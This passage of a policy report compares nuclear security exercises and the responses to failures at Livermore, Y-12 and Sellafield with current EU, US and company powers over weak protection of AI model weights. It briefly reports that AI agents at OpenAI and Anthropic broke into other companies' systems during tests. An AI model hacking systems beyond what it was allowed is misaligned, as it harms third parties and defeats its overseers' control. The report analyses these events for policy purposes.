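Ending the findings is fairly easy to reconcile with section 170D. The section requires the NRC to ensure that licensees correct material defects, but not to grade them or issue violations. Sampling a plant's repairs might not be enough to "ensure" correction, because inspectors could miss a material defect from an exercise, so checking every serious one would be safer. The NRC must also describe the results of each evaluation to Congress. It can do that without labels, but a description that left out whether the attackers had disabled the whole target set would be hard to call complete.

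It is more doubtful that the law allows the NRC to stop running exercises itself. The Commission "shall conduct security evaluations" that include force-on-force exercises, and the NRC could argue that it conducts an evaluation when its inspectors watch and judge an exercise. Congress did not specify who must write the scenario or supply the attackers. But the section's conflict-of-interest clause counts against this argument, because the NRC's three current safeguards do not apply when a licensee runs its own exercise.

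The clause lets the Commission decide which safeguards are necessary, but Safford recorded no such decision for the exercises after 2028. The NRC's General Counsel had no legal objection to King's package. However, that package kept the NRC in charge of the exercises, so the clearance does not cover the Commission's later step.

Lyman's claim in April that the change violates the congressional mandate therefore goes further than the text clearly supports. His later description, "legally dubious", is fairer. If the transition plan had the NRC still choose the targets, approve the scenario and require independent attackers, the arrangement would probably satisfy the statute. It would be much harder to defend if the licensee controlled all of these and the NRC only sent observers.

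### Penalties and the incentive to soften the test

A licensee can lower its chance of failing an exercise by improving its defences or by making the exercise easier. A penalty for failure rewards both. Suppose that losing would cost a licensee $1 million and that it has a 10% chance of losing, so its expected loss is $100,000. It has two ways to reduce that chance to 4%:

- **Build a barrier for $50,000.** This saves $60,000 in expected penalties, so the licensee comes out $10,000 ahead.
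- **Spend $10,000 on persuading the regulator to drop the hardest scenario.** This also saves $60,000, and the licensee comes out $50,000 ahead.

The licensee does better by arguing than by building the barrier. Winning the argument improves the plant's record but leaves its defences the same. The barrier is then no longer worth building, because cutting the remaining risk in the same proportion, from 4% to 1.6%, would save only $24,000.

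With a penalty of $10 million, the barrier would save $240,000 even after the licensee had softened the test, so the licensee would build it. But it would also pay up to $240,000 to get the hardest scenario dropped as well, since that would lower its chance of losing from 4% to 1.6%. A heavier penalty can therefore produce better defences and a less informative test at the same time. If the regulator refused to negotiate over scenarios, the licensee would build the barrier with the $1 million penalty. (The example ignores the licensee's wish to survive a real attack and its other legal duties, both of which favour the barrier.)

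Heavy penalties can also affect the people who judge the exercise. An inspector who knows that a rating of "ineffective" will cost a company millions may want more certainty before giving it, and could choose "indeterminate" instead. The public record does not show whether NRC inspectors have ever reasoned this way. In three years, five exercises were rated indeterminate and three ineffective, so a few such decisions would change the failure rate considerably.

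Removing the penalty takes away much of the motive to fight over the test, but apparently not all of it. Every failed exercise since 2018 led to a Green finding, which brought no fine and did not move the plant in the Action Matrix, yet the industry still asked the NRC to stop running exercises. Retests, staffing costs and embarrassment may matter more to licensees than the colour of the finding.

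If a loss no longer counts against a licensee, the licensee has less to fear from a hard scenario written by someone else. The argument for exercises without penalties is therefore also an argument for keeping them independent, which weakens the case for the 2026 changes as a package. Cost and the licensee's better knowledge of its plant are still reasons to let it run the exercises, but an NRC team would have that knowledge too if the licensee had no reason to withhold it.

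A regulator could also treat a lost exercise as information, require the licensee to repair the weakness by a fixed date, and penalise it only for missing the date or concealing what went wrong. The licensee would then gain less by arguing about the scenario. It might still prefer an easy exercise, since it does not have to pay to repair a weakness that nobody finds.

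## Where failure has stopped work or led to prosecution

The NRC can shut a plant down over poor security, but a failed exercise normally leads only to repairs. Some bodies that guard nuclear material or state secrets against theft have gone further after security failures, by halting work, replacing a guard company, cutting a contractor's pay, withholding new secrets and going to court.

### Livermore's failed exercise

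Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California designs nuclear weapons for the Department of Energy (DOE). The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a branch of DOE, oversees the laboratory and pays a contractor to run it. In 2008 the laboratory kept plutonium and highly enriched uranium in a complex called the Superblock. This included Category I material, which is weapons-grade and needs the strongest protection, and Category II material, smaller amounts that a thief could combine into a Category I quantity.

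In April 2008, inspectors from DOE's Office of Independent Oversight staged a force-on-force exercise at Livermore. The mock attackers beat the guards and reached simulated nuclear material, according to *Livermore Mock Terrorists Exercise Ends in Debacle* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. Unnamed officials told The Washington Times (2008) that the test was unrealistically hard because the attackers started inside the perimeter fences and had extensive inside knowledge, while the defenders could not use their weapons freely.

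Those objections are partly valid, but they do not explain most of what the inspectors saw. The fullest public account is *Nuclear Security* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Guards did not go to the fighting positions in their response plan, communicated badly and were slow to put on chemical masks. An armoured vehicle with a multi-barrelled machine gun, which the security plan treated as key to the defence, had many technical faults. The laboratory had reported completing every required test of the vehicle, but those tests measured how quickly officers could reach and position the gun, not how well it would work in an attack.

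DOE inspectors rate whole areas of security rather than using the NRC's outcomes for exercises. They gave Livermore the lowest rating, "significant weakness", for its guard force and for its protection of classified documents and media. They rated its alarms and barriers, and its management of the security programme, as needing improvement. They recorded 54 deficiencies, 16 of them in cybersecurity. Yet NNSA's local office had rated the laboratory's security 100% satisfactory in September 2007, relying partly on the contractor's own records instead of testing the guards independently.

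### Livermore's repairs and lost fee

NNSA's *Security Inspection of Livermore Lab Completed* (2008) records that NNSA sent security experts to assess the laboratory's response soon after the inspectors' first briefing. The laboratory drew up plans with 257 milestones and started work without waiting for approval from NNSA and DOE, which reviewed the plans until December. It held two full-scale exercises in August and two more in November, and its guards succeeded in all four. The extra training raised guards' overtime by 30% and left a $5.5 million gap in the security budget, which NNSA filled.

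When DOE's inspectors returned in April 2009, the guards "quickly repelled" a mock assault, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *U.S. Department of Energy review shows strengthened security posture at Lawrence Livermore* (2009). This was the fifth reported success in a year, although the laboratory had conducted the first four exercises itself. Five straight passes are much better evidence than one, but even if the attacks were alike, that record would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with the site losing up to 45% of such attacks.

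The laboratory's earlier improvements did not last, which is another reason for caution. Inspectors gave its protection of classified material the lowest rating in 1999 and a satisfactory rating six months later. They criticised the guards' training and command in 2002, but the guards performed well in 2006. Both problems were back in 2008. GAO therefore recommended that NNSA tie part of the contractor's pay to sustaining its security improvements.

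NNSA had already cut that pay. According to NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2008 Performance Evaluation Report* (2008), the contractor earned about $1.3 million of the $14.3 million in incentive fees available for operations. The $13.1 million it did not earn is 35 times the NRC's maximum penalty for one day of a violation. It is unclear how much of the loss came from the exercise, because the category also covered safety and the environment, where NNSA also criticised the laboratory's performance.

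None of these accounts reports that the exercise halted work at the Superblock, and the evaluation credits the laboratory with improving security "without mission impact". A safety problem had interrupted work in the same complex for about 16 months in 2005 and 2006. DOE and NNSA could evidently stop work there, but apparently did not consider the failed exercise a reason to do so.

### Whether the failure led to the removal of the plutonium

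Livermore no longer has any Category I or II material. It would be easy to conclude that the government took it away because the guards had lost, but the dates rule that out:

- **December 2006.** NNSA's *Special Nuclear Materials Being Drawn Down at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* (2006) announced that the first shipment had left and that nearly all the nuclear material would follow by 2014.
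- **January 2008.** NNSA's *Consolidation of Nuclear Weapons Material Continues* (2008) reported another shipment and gave a new target of 2012, which the agency had announced the month before.
- **April 2008.** The guards lost the exercise.
- **September 2012.** The last Category I and II material left.

GAO gives a slightly different order of events, in which the target was still 2014 when DOE endorsed the removal in March 2008. But the January announcement came before the exercise, and *Overview of the De-Inventory Effort at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* (Riley, 2013) also dates the faster schedule to late 2007. The main motive was to save money on security by keeping such material at fewer sites, according to *LLNL Activity Report for Week Ending September 21, 2012* (Plaue, 2012), a memorandum for a federal nuclear safety board.

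The planned removal of the material may have contributed to the failure. Because the material was going to leave, DOE let Livermore prepare for the attacker DOE had defined in 2003 instead of the more demanding one it had adopted in 2005, and the guards who lost in April 2008 faced the 2003 attacker. DOE also suspended planned security upgrades at the Superblock and spent the money on the removal. Laboratory security officials told GAO that experienced employees left once they learned that the site would lose its material.

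The government also could not have removed the plutonium as an emergency measure. Staff had to stabilise about 1,700 items before shipping them, and preparing a single package of plutonium oxide took around two months. The processing equipment already ran day and night, and other sites had no room for unpackaged material. GAO agreed with the laboratory that there was no feasible way to speed up the work much. The last shipment came almost four and a half years after the exercise, so the guards had to improve in the meantime.

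The removal still reduced danger more thoroughly than the changes in any of the other cases, because a thief who gets into the Superblock now finds only small quantities. It was also cheap. The laboratory expected it to cost $41.3 million over five years, excluding inflation and contingencies, and the Los Alamos Daily Post's *NNSA completes removal of high security special nuclear material from LLNL* gives annual savings of about $40 million. Most of the material went to other guarded sites, so the country has fewer places to defend, but those places hold more material. Livermore's scientists now go to sites such as Los Alamos for work that needs larger quantities.

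### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee, another NNSA site, makes weapons parts and stores bomb-grade uranium. It planned to spend about $150 million on security in the 2012 fiscal year. Early on 28 July 2012, three anti-nuclear activists cut through three fences, reached the uranium storage building, and splashed blood and painted slogans on its outside. They did not get inside. Prosecutors charged them with trespassing and damaging property.

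Guards knew almost at once that alarms had gone off but responded slowly. The first officer to arrive noticed the activists only when they walked up to his vehicle to surrender, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012). Other officers heard hammering on the wall and assumed it was maintenance. A fixed camera covering the activists' entry point had been broken for about six months.

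The compensatory measure for the broken camera outlasted its purpose. When an alarm sounded where equipment was out of order, Y-12 sent officers to look. Federal officials said they believed they had no power to make the contractor repair the equipment while such measures were in place. One added that compensatory measures could become permanent because of cost. At Pantex, a sister plant in Texas, federal officials had to approve compensatory measures. After the break-in, NNSA's managers concluded that Y-12 should have had the same rule.

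On 1 August, four days after the break-in, B&W Y-12, the company that ran the site, ordered a halt to nuclear operations, and NNSA backed it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation described the halt as week-long when it began, but it lasted two weeks. Staff moved all the weapons-usable material into vaults or similar rooms. *Nuclear operations resume at Y-12 under greater federal oversight* (Huotari, 2012) reports that NNSA allowed work to resume on 15 August, after the site had improved security and given every employee more security training. The guards also received extra tactical training.

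The halt reduced the danger because uranium is harder to steal from a locked vault than from a workshop. It also gave the site time to train people who would otherwise have been working. But two weeks was too short to repair a whole security system. The Inspector General's report, published two weeks after the restart, still recommended checking that all critical equipment worked, and one camera had broken again within days of its repair.

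### Replacing the guard company

At the time of the break-in, NNSA had one contract with B&W Y-12, which looked after the cameras and alarms, and another with WSI Oak Ridge, which supplied the guards. By 15 August, NNSA had made WSI a subcontractor of B&W Y-12. It also told B&W Y-12 to explain within 30 days why it should not lose its own contract. In September, following NNSA's recommendation, B&W Y-12 announced that it would terminate WSI's contract. The handover began on 1 October and took about a month.

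Oak Ridge Today quoted WSI's general manager as saying that all its employees still had positions, many of them with B&W Y-12. The site therefore changed its guard company but kept most of its guards. The change still had a purpose, since NNSA wanted a single chain of command and the DOE Office of Inspector General had found that dividing responsibility for guards and equipment led to conflicting priorities. But it also put B&W Y-12, the company responsible for the broken camera, in charge of the guards.

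The DOE Office of Inspector General confirmed that, before WSI left, many of its captains, lieutenants and officers received advance copies of a security knowledge test, with the answers. DOE inspectors had planned to use the test in their follow-up inspection. The leak makes it harder to know how much the guards had learned from the training that helped justify the restart. Later, POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* reported an audit finding that the site had spent more than $50 million on physical security without a comprehensive way to make its security and access systems work together.

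### Losing a facility clearance

A private company that does classified work for the US government needs a facility clearance, an official decision that it may access classified information. The rules are in 32 CFR Part 117. Section 117.9, *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* (eCFR), applies to nearly all contractors with such a clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency carries out the security reviews for most defence contractors.

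A company with an unsatisfactory review can expect the agency to invalidate its clearance, which works like a suspension. The company generally cannot take on new classified contracts or receive new classified material, although its government customers may let it finish essential work. To restore the clearance, it normally has to correct the problems and satisfy the agency in another review, so the length of the suspension depends largely on the company. If the problems are serious enough or the company does not fix them, the agency can revoke the clearance. The company then has to give up its classified material, and to get a new clearance it would have to qualify from the beginning.

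Invalidation stops the government from sending a company more classified material, but it does not protect what the company already holds. If 1,000 classified drawings are in a room with a poor lock, they remain at risk until the company repairs the lock or the government takes them back. Invalidation still gives a company that depends on classified contracts a strong incentive to fix its security, because the company cannot win new ones and the government does not have to prove an offence in court first.

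### The prosecution of Sellafield

Sellafield, in north-west England, manages more radioactive waste than any other site in the world. Its state-owned operator, Sellafield Ltd, must follow a security plan approved by its regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, and in June 2024 it pleaded guilty to three offences of failing to do so. *Sellafield Ltd fined £332,500 for cyber security shortfalls* (Office for Nuclear Regulation, 2024) describes two of them. By March 2021 the company had not arranged the annual security check of its operational technology, the computers that control equipment, and by March 2022 it had not arranged one for its ordinary IT systems. Both checks required an outside tester from an authorised scheme. The case also covered poor protection of sensitive nuclear information.

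Two of the three charges therefore concerned missing tests. Such charges close a loophole, because a company that could be punished only for bad results could avoid punishment by not testing.

Other evidence suggested that the tests would have found many weaknesses. NucNet, a nuclear news agency, reported a finding that 75% of the company's servers were vulnerable to attack. In 2023 one of the regulator's inspectors noted that ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, could disrupt work to make the site's most hazardous areas safer. Normal IT operations might take up to 18 months to return, according to teiss' *Sellafield nuclear facility fined £332,000 over significant data security failings*. The regulator found no sign that anyone had exploited the weaknesses.

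The regulator had also tried persuasion before prosecuting. Paul Fyfe, one of its senior directors, said in ITV News' *Sellafield fined more than £330,000 for cybersecurity failings* (2024) that the failings had been known for a considerable time and that the company had not responded effectively to the regulator's interventions and guidance.

The Chief Magistrate, Paul Goldspring, fined the company £332,500 in October 2024, after placing its culpability at the high end of medium and taking account of its guilty plea and public funding. With prosecution costs, it had to pay about £386,000. A heavy fine would have taken money from a publicly funded clean-up, and no shareholder would have lost anything, so he had little scope to punish the company financially.

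Neither the charges nor the sentence stopped work at the site. A general halt would have made little sense, since the waste would still need looking after and work to make it safer would be delayed. By the time of sentencing, Sellafield Ltd said it had already made significant improvements, according to BBC News' *Sellafield fined for cyber security breaches*. That is weaker evidence of improvement than there was at Livermore, where DOE's inspectors went back and tested the guards again.

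### What the responses achieved

| Case | Who acted | What stopped | What restored normal work | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore's failed exercise | NNSA and the laboratory | Apparently nothing | Work continued during repairs | One year to a successful re-inspection |
| Break-in at Y-12 | B&W Y-12, with NNSA's support | Nuclear operations | Security improvements, training and NNSA's permission | Two weeks |
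| Unsatisfactory clearance review | The government's security agency | New classified work | Repairs and another review | Depends on the company |
| Sellafield's offences | The regulator and a court | Apparently nothing | Work continued | Over three and a half years from the first charged date to the sentence |

Moving Y-12's uranium into vaults made theft harder within days, and Livermore's extra exercises gave its guards practice they had lacked. Suspending a clearance keeps the danger from growing. The Sellafield fine could improve safety only by persuading the company or others to behave differently. Livermore's lost fee worked the same way, but it was about 30 times as large at rough exchange rates, and it reduced the income of a contractor partly owned by private companies.

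A government that owns the material can act quickly because it can move uranium, withhold a fee or change a contract without first establishing a violation. It also bears the cost of stopping work. A private licensee can contest an NRC order, and it loses its income from electricity during a shutdown. A government that commissions classified work is in a similar position to an owner, because it owns the secrets and can decline to share more of them.

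But public ownership does not guarantee a quick response. Sellafield belongs to the British state, and its failings lasted four years. At Y-12, federal officials knew about the growing repair backlog and acted only after the activists had embarrassed them. An owner also has a budget to protect, which is partly why Livermore's guards were preparing for a weaker attacker. The warning there came from DOE inspectors who did not manage the laboratory. Six months earlier, the office that did oversee it had found everything satisfactory.

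## What governments and companies can already do about weak protection of model weights

The US government could send mock attackers into Livermore because it owned the plutonium there, but private companies own the weights of the most capable AI models. No government has publicly reported staging a mock theft of those weights.

According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), the White House has finalised a voluntary framework for measuring how well advanced US models can hack. But a model's hacking skill has little to do with how hard its weights are to steal. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Associated Press, 2026) describes an exercise in which the AI developer Anthropic and US intelligence agencies used the company's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in sensitive government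 systems. The model found some within hours. A test of weight protection would instead have the government look for weaknesses in the company's defences.

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor the US laws described below set a penalty for failing such a test. A regulator that learned of weak protection would have to use more general powers, and the EU's are the broadest.

### The European duty to protect a model

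The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning the most capable models. The law presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 (reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*) requires these developers to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article does not define "adequate" or specify what kind of attacker the protection must stop.

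Under the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), each signatory sets a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers its defences should withstand, including insiders and non-state outsiders. Nuclear regulators define the attackers that plants must prepare for, but the code leaves this to each developer, so two companies with equally dangerous models could prepare for very different thieves and both comply.

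The code then lists protections for unreleased weights. A developer should keep a register of every device that stores them, encrypt them in storage and in transit, raise an alert if someone copies them to an unmanaged device, and limit who can access them. The developer can use other measures instead if they achieve the same objectives. The commitment doesn't apply to a model less capable than one anybody can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

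Signatories also agree to "frequent red-teaming", in which testers play the attackers, and to outside security reviews if their own expertise is inadequate. Red-teaming is the closest European equivalent to a force-on-force exercise, but the developer organises it and decides how much is "appropriate". Before releasing a model, the developer sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain how the defences meet the Security Goal and include any available outside security reviews. It must also describe how far the defences follow relevant guidance, such as that of RAND, a US research organisation. RAND's security levels run from 1 to 5, based on how capable an attacker the defences can withstand.

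The code's signatories promise to proceed with a model's development, release or use only if its systemic risks, including those that theft would create, are acceptable. If they are not, the developer must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, improve its defences and assess the risks again. A company that found its weights easy to steal could therefore have to stop training as well as postpone a release. But the company itself judges whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria that it wrote.

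Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic-language news report. A developer that has not signed still has the duty under Article 55 and must show that it complies in some other way.

### From a request for information to a fine

The AI Office began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls informal technical dialogue with developers the "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

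The AI Office's first formal power is to request documents or information. If the answers are insufficient to assess compliance, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 of the EU AI Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. Before either kind of evaluation, it must consult the board that represents the member states.

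Evaluations could be extensive under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted in July 2026. Evaluators may demand the weights, the source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. They can also get every level of access that the developer gives its employees, and can require the developer to switch off logs that would record the evaluators' activity.

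These rules were probably not written with a mock theft in mind. Because the developer has to let the evaluators in, they would not learn whether an outsider could break in, but they could test what a dishonest employee could do. An independent expert could use an ordinary researcher's account, with logging left on, to copy a dummy file stored alongside the weights to an outside computer. If no alarm sounded, that would be good evidence that a real employee could take the model. A developer might object that Article 92 covers evaluations of a model rather than of a company's network. The AI Office could answer that the article lets it assess compliance with the whole Act, including the duty to protect the model's infrastructure.

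An evaluation also creates a security risk because it gives more people access to the weights. The regulation requires experts to maintain security protocols, which the European Commission must check before appointing the experts.

If the expert gets the file out, the European Commission can choose from several responses:

- **Require mitigation.** Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can do this if the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". One easily copied file might not be enough, but easily copied weights of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon probably would be.
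- **Restrict, withdraw or recall the model.** The same article allows this "where necessary and appropriate", and the clause doesn't mention a prior evaluation.
- **Make promises binding.** If the developer offers to fix the weakness during formal talks, the European Commission can turn the offer into a binding commitment, a step similar to an NRC confirmatory action letter.
- **Fine the developer.** The maximum under the European Commission's *Article 101* is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the infringement must be intentional or negligent.

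One clause of Article 93 lets the European Commission request whatever measures a developer needs to take to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright. Oddly, the clause omits Article 55, which contains the security duty. The Commission can therefore request corrections to a developer's paperwork more easily than it can request encryption of the developer's weights, which requires an evaluation that raises a serious concern. It can still fine the developer for breaching Article 55, because Article 101 covers any relevant provision of the Act.

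For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the European Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The July regulation also lets the European Commission act faster. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage, it can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence points to an infringement at first sight, and a successful mock theft might well be enough. However, a developer could challenge the order in court by arguing that the Act authorised the Commission to write procedural rules for evaluations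 and fines, not to give itself a new power over the market.

### Models in training or in internal use

Restricting a model's release does little to prevent theft before the release. If a company finishes the main training run in March and plans to release the model in September, a thief who copies the weights in April has the model five months before any customer.

The Act probably requires the company to protect the weights in April. Recital 115, in the Act's preamble, calls for cybersecurity protection "if appropriate, along the entire model lifecycle" (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). Under European Commission guidelines (2025), that lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, in which a model acquires its general abilities, and includes everything the developer does to the model afterwards.

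Developers must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10²⁵ threshold. Because developers plan their computing needs in advance, the guidelines expect them to estimate the total compute before the training run begins. So months before a model's release, the AI Office can know about it and ask how the developer protects it.

However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). A company that never intends to sell a model could therefore argue that the Act does not cover that model. The argument is weaker if the company does intend to sell it, because the European Commission interprets the Act as treating a model in training and the version later sold as the same model.

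A model can count as placed on the market even if its developer uses it only internally. Under the guidelines, this happens when the model is used for processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that checks every customer's request before another model answers it would probably qualify. It is less clear whether a model that only helps researchers design its successor would qualify, and that may also be the model a thief wants most.

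Even where the Act covers an unreleased model, Articles 92, 93 and 101 do not mention stopping a training run. The European Commission might try to require a pause as a mitigation measure, but Article 93 more explicitly lets it restrict a model's availability on the market. The Commission could also fine a developer for weak protection during training, but the fine would not interrupt the training.

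### The information requests of August 2026

Until August the EU had to rely on companies' goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that OpenAI offered the European Commission access to one of its cybersecurity models, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had not led to access. Only Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos directly.

Then AI models broke into other companies' systems during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies told the European Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In late August the Commission sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Borak (2026) described this as the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act in *AI companies get information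 requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides the requests into two sets. It says the first, on training data and copyright, went to more than 30 companies. The second covered how developers guard their models against physical, human and AI-related risks, use outside evaluators, and monitor models after release. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) adds that the security questions went only to selected developers. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, explained that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of the others.

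The European Commission did not at first name the companies it had asked for information, but AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, a Swiss news agency report, later identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic. In the report, Virkkunen said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. She also warned that terrorists could one day get hold of highly capable models, which is a reason to worry about theft as well as release.

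By 11 October the European Commission was still reviewing the replies, and Arab48 noted that a request does not mean a company has broken the law. There was no public sign that the Commission had used its legal powers to evaluate a model, order a measure or impose a fine. The AI Office may also learn of weak security through the confidential channel it has opened for whistleblowers.

### State laws and federal action in the United States

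California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

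The law doesn't set a level of protection, so a developer's liability depends on what it promised. A company that promises to encrypt its weights everywhere could face a penalty for leaving a copy unencrypted, while another with equally poor security could escape one by promising less. The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Under the clause on model weights, a developer must report a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury, which may not happen for years after a thief quietly copies a model.

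New York's RAISE Act, as amended, largely follows California's approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state's law provides for suspending a model because its weights are poorly protected.

Congress has considered a requirement closer to a licence. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, but Congress has not enacted it. The bill would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and forbid developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. As introduced, it would apparently still let a developer release a model that did badly in the tests.

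The federal government has restricted deployment once. In June 2026, the Trump administration directed Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. It said publicly that the government's concern, a potential security issue, did not justify the restriction. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists asked the government to lift the directive, arguing that the models were not uniquely good at finding flaws and that defenders needed them.

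The directive shows that a government can take a leading model out of use within days, even though a presidential order issued 10 days earlier had made federal vetting of new models voluntary. The Associated Press does not connect the directive to any test of how well Anthropic protected its weights. The legal basis of the directive is unclear, whereas an NRC order is based on published rules that a licensee can read in advance.

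In September 2026 President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Forbes' *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (2026) lists the accord's main elements as internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. An auditor could examine weight security and might find problems that a developer's own staff had missed. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so a bad audit would mainly harm a company's reputation.

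### What the companies have promised

Because weak security has so few legal consequences, much depends on the companies' own safety frameworks. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped this pledge in the version of its framework that took effect in February 2026, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. Weak security would therefore be least likely to stop Anthropic's work when it had little or no lead over its competitors.

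The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was stricter on paper. It required strong security controls for models with "High" capability in a dangerous field. At the next level, "Critical", OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends a RAND security level for each of several dangerous capabilities. Because these are recommendations, the company has more freedom to decide what to do if it falls short.

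OpenAI had to apply its rule in the summer of 2026. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 18 August it disclosed that it had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run.

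OpenAI itself decided to end the pause. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it started the large run on 28 August, classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and began a limited release two days later. No law required it to prove to anyone outside the company that the new controls worked before it resumed. At Y-12, by contrast, the contractor needed NNSA's permission to restart nuclear operations.

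The pause still shows that a leading developer can stop selected work for lack of security and restart it within weeks. It also shows that a restriction can be partial, since only work that fell short of the controls had to stop on 7 August. But OpenAI acted because of what Astra could do and after its agents had attacked another company, not because testers had stolen its weights, so it is less certain how OpenAI would respond to a failed theft test.

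### The powers side by side

The table covers the position in October 2026.

| Power | Trigger | What it reaches | Used so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU request for information | Need to check compliance | Released models; probably also models in training that are headed for the market, and some internal use | Yes, in August 2026 |
| EU evaluation | Insufficient information, or investigation of a systemic risk | Same as above | No known case |
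| EU mitigation measures | Serious concern after an evaluation | Deployment; possibly internal use and training | No known case |
| EU restriction, withdrawal or recall | "Where necessary and appropriate" | Deployment | No known case |
| EU interim measures | Urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement | Deployment; other measures possible | No known case |
| EU fine | Intentional or negligent infringement | Any stage at which the Act's duties apply, but it does not stop the work | No known case |
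| California penalty | Breach of SB 53, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework | Protection of unreleased weights, but it does not stop the work | No known case |
| New York penalty | Breach of the RAISE Act | Similar to California | Not in force until January 2027 |
| US federal directive | A potential security issue, on an unclear legal basis | Deployment | Yes, against Anthropic in June 2026 |
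| Risk Evaluation Act | Refusal to take part in federal testing | Deployment | Not law |
| White House accord | An audit, with no enforceable consequence | Depends on the company | Signed in September 2026 |
| OpenAI's own pause | Work that does not meet its security controls | Internal use and training | Yes, in August 2026 |

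## How to respond when model weight protection fails a government test

Suppose a government team attacks a developer's systems with the developer's permission and reaches the weights of its most capable model. No government appears to have published a procedure for responding, and researchers have written far more about protecting weights than about what to do when protection fails. The response proposed here takes most of its measures from that research and its structure from nuclear security. Its grades, deadlines and sums of money are illustrations, not official policy.

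### RAND's attackers and security levels

The most detailed guide, *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords and bribing employees to an armed break-in. It sorts attackers into five categories of increasing ability. Each RAND security level is the protection needed against the category with the same number, so a developer at level 3 can probably stop a category 3 attacker but may not stop a category 4 one.

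| RAND security level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of measures added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try targets at random | Basic encryption, a log of who opens the weights |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, a mock attack by an outside firm |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest employees | A few central storage sites, software that makes copying hard |
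| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of defence |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The upper levels are less certain than the table suggests. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on the measures for the first two levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought the measures for RAND security level 3 would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder category 5 attackers. The study concluded that nobody could yet achieve RAND security level 5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo has since proposed a national effort to reach it.

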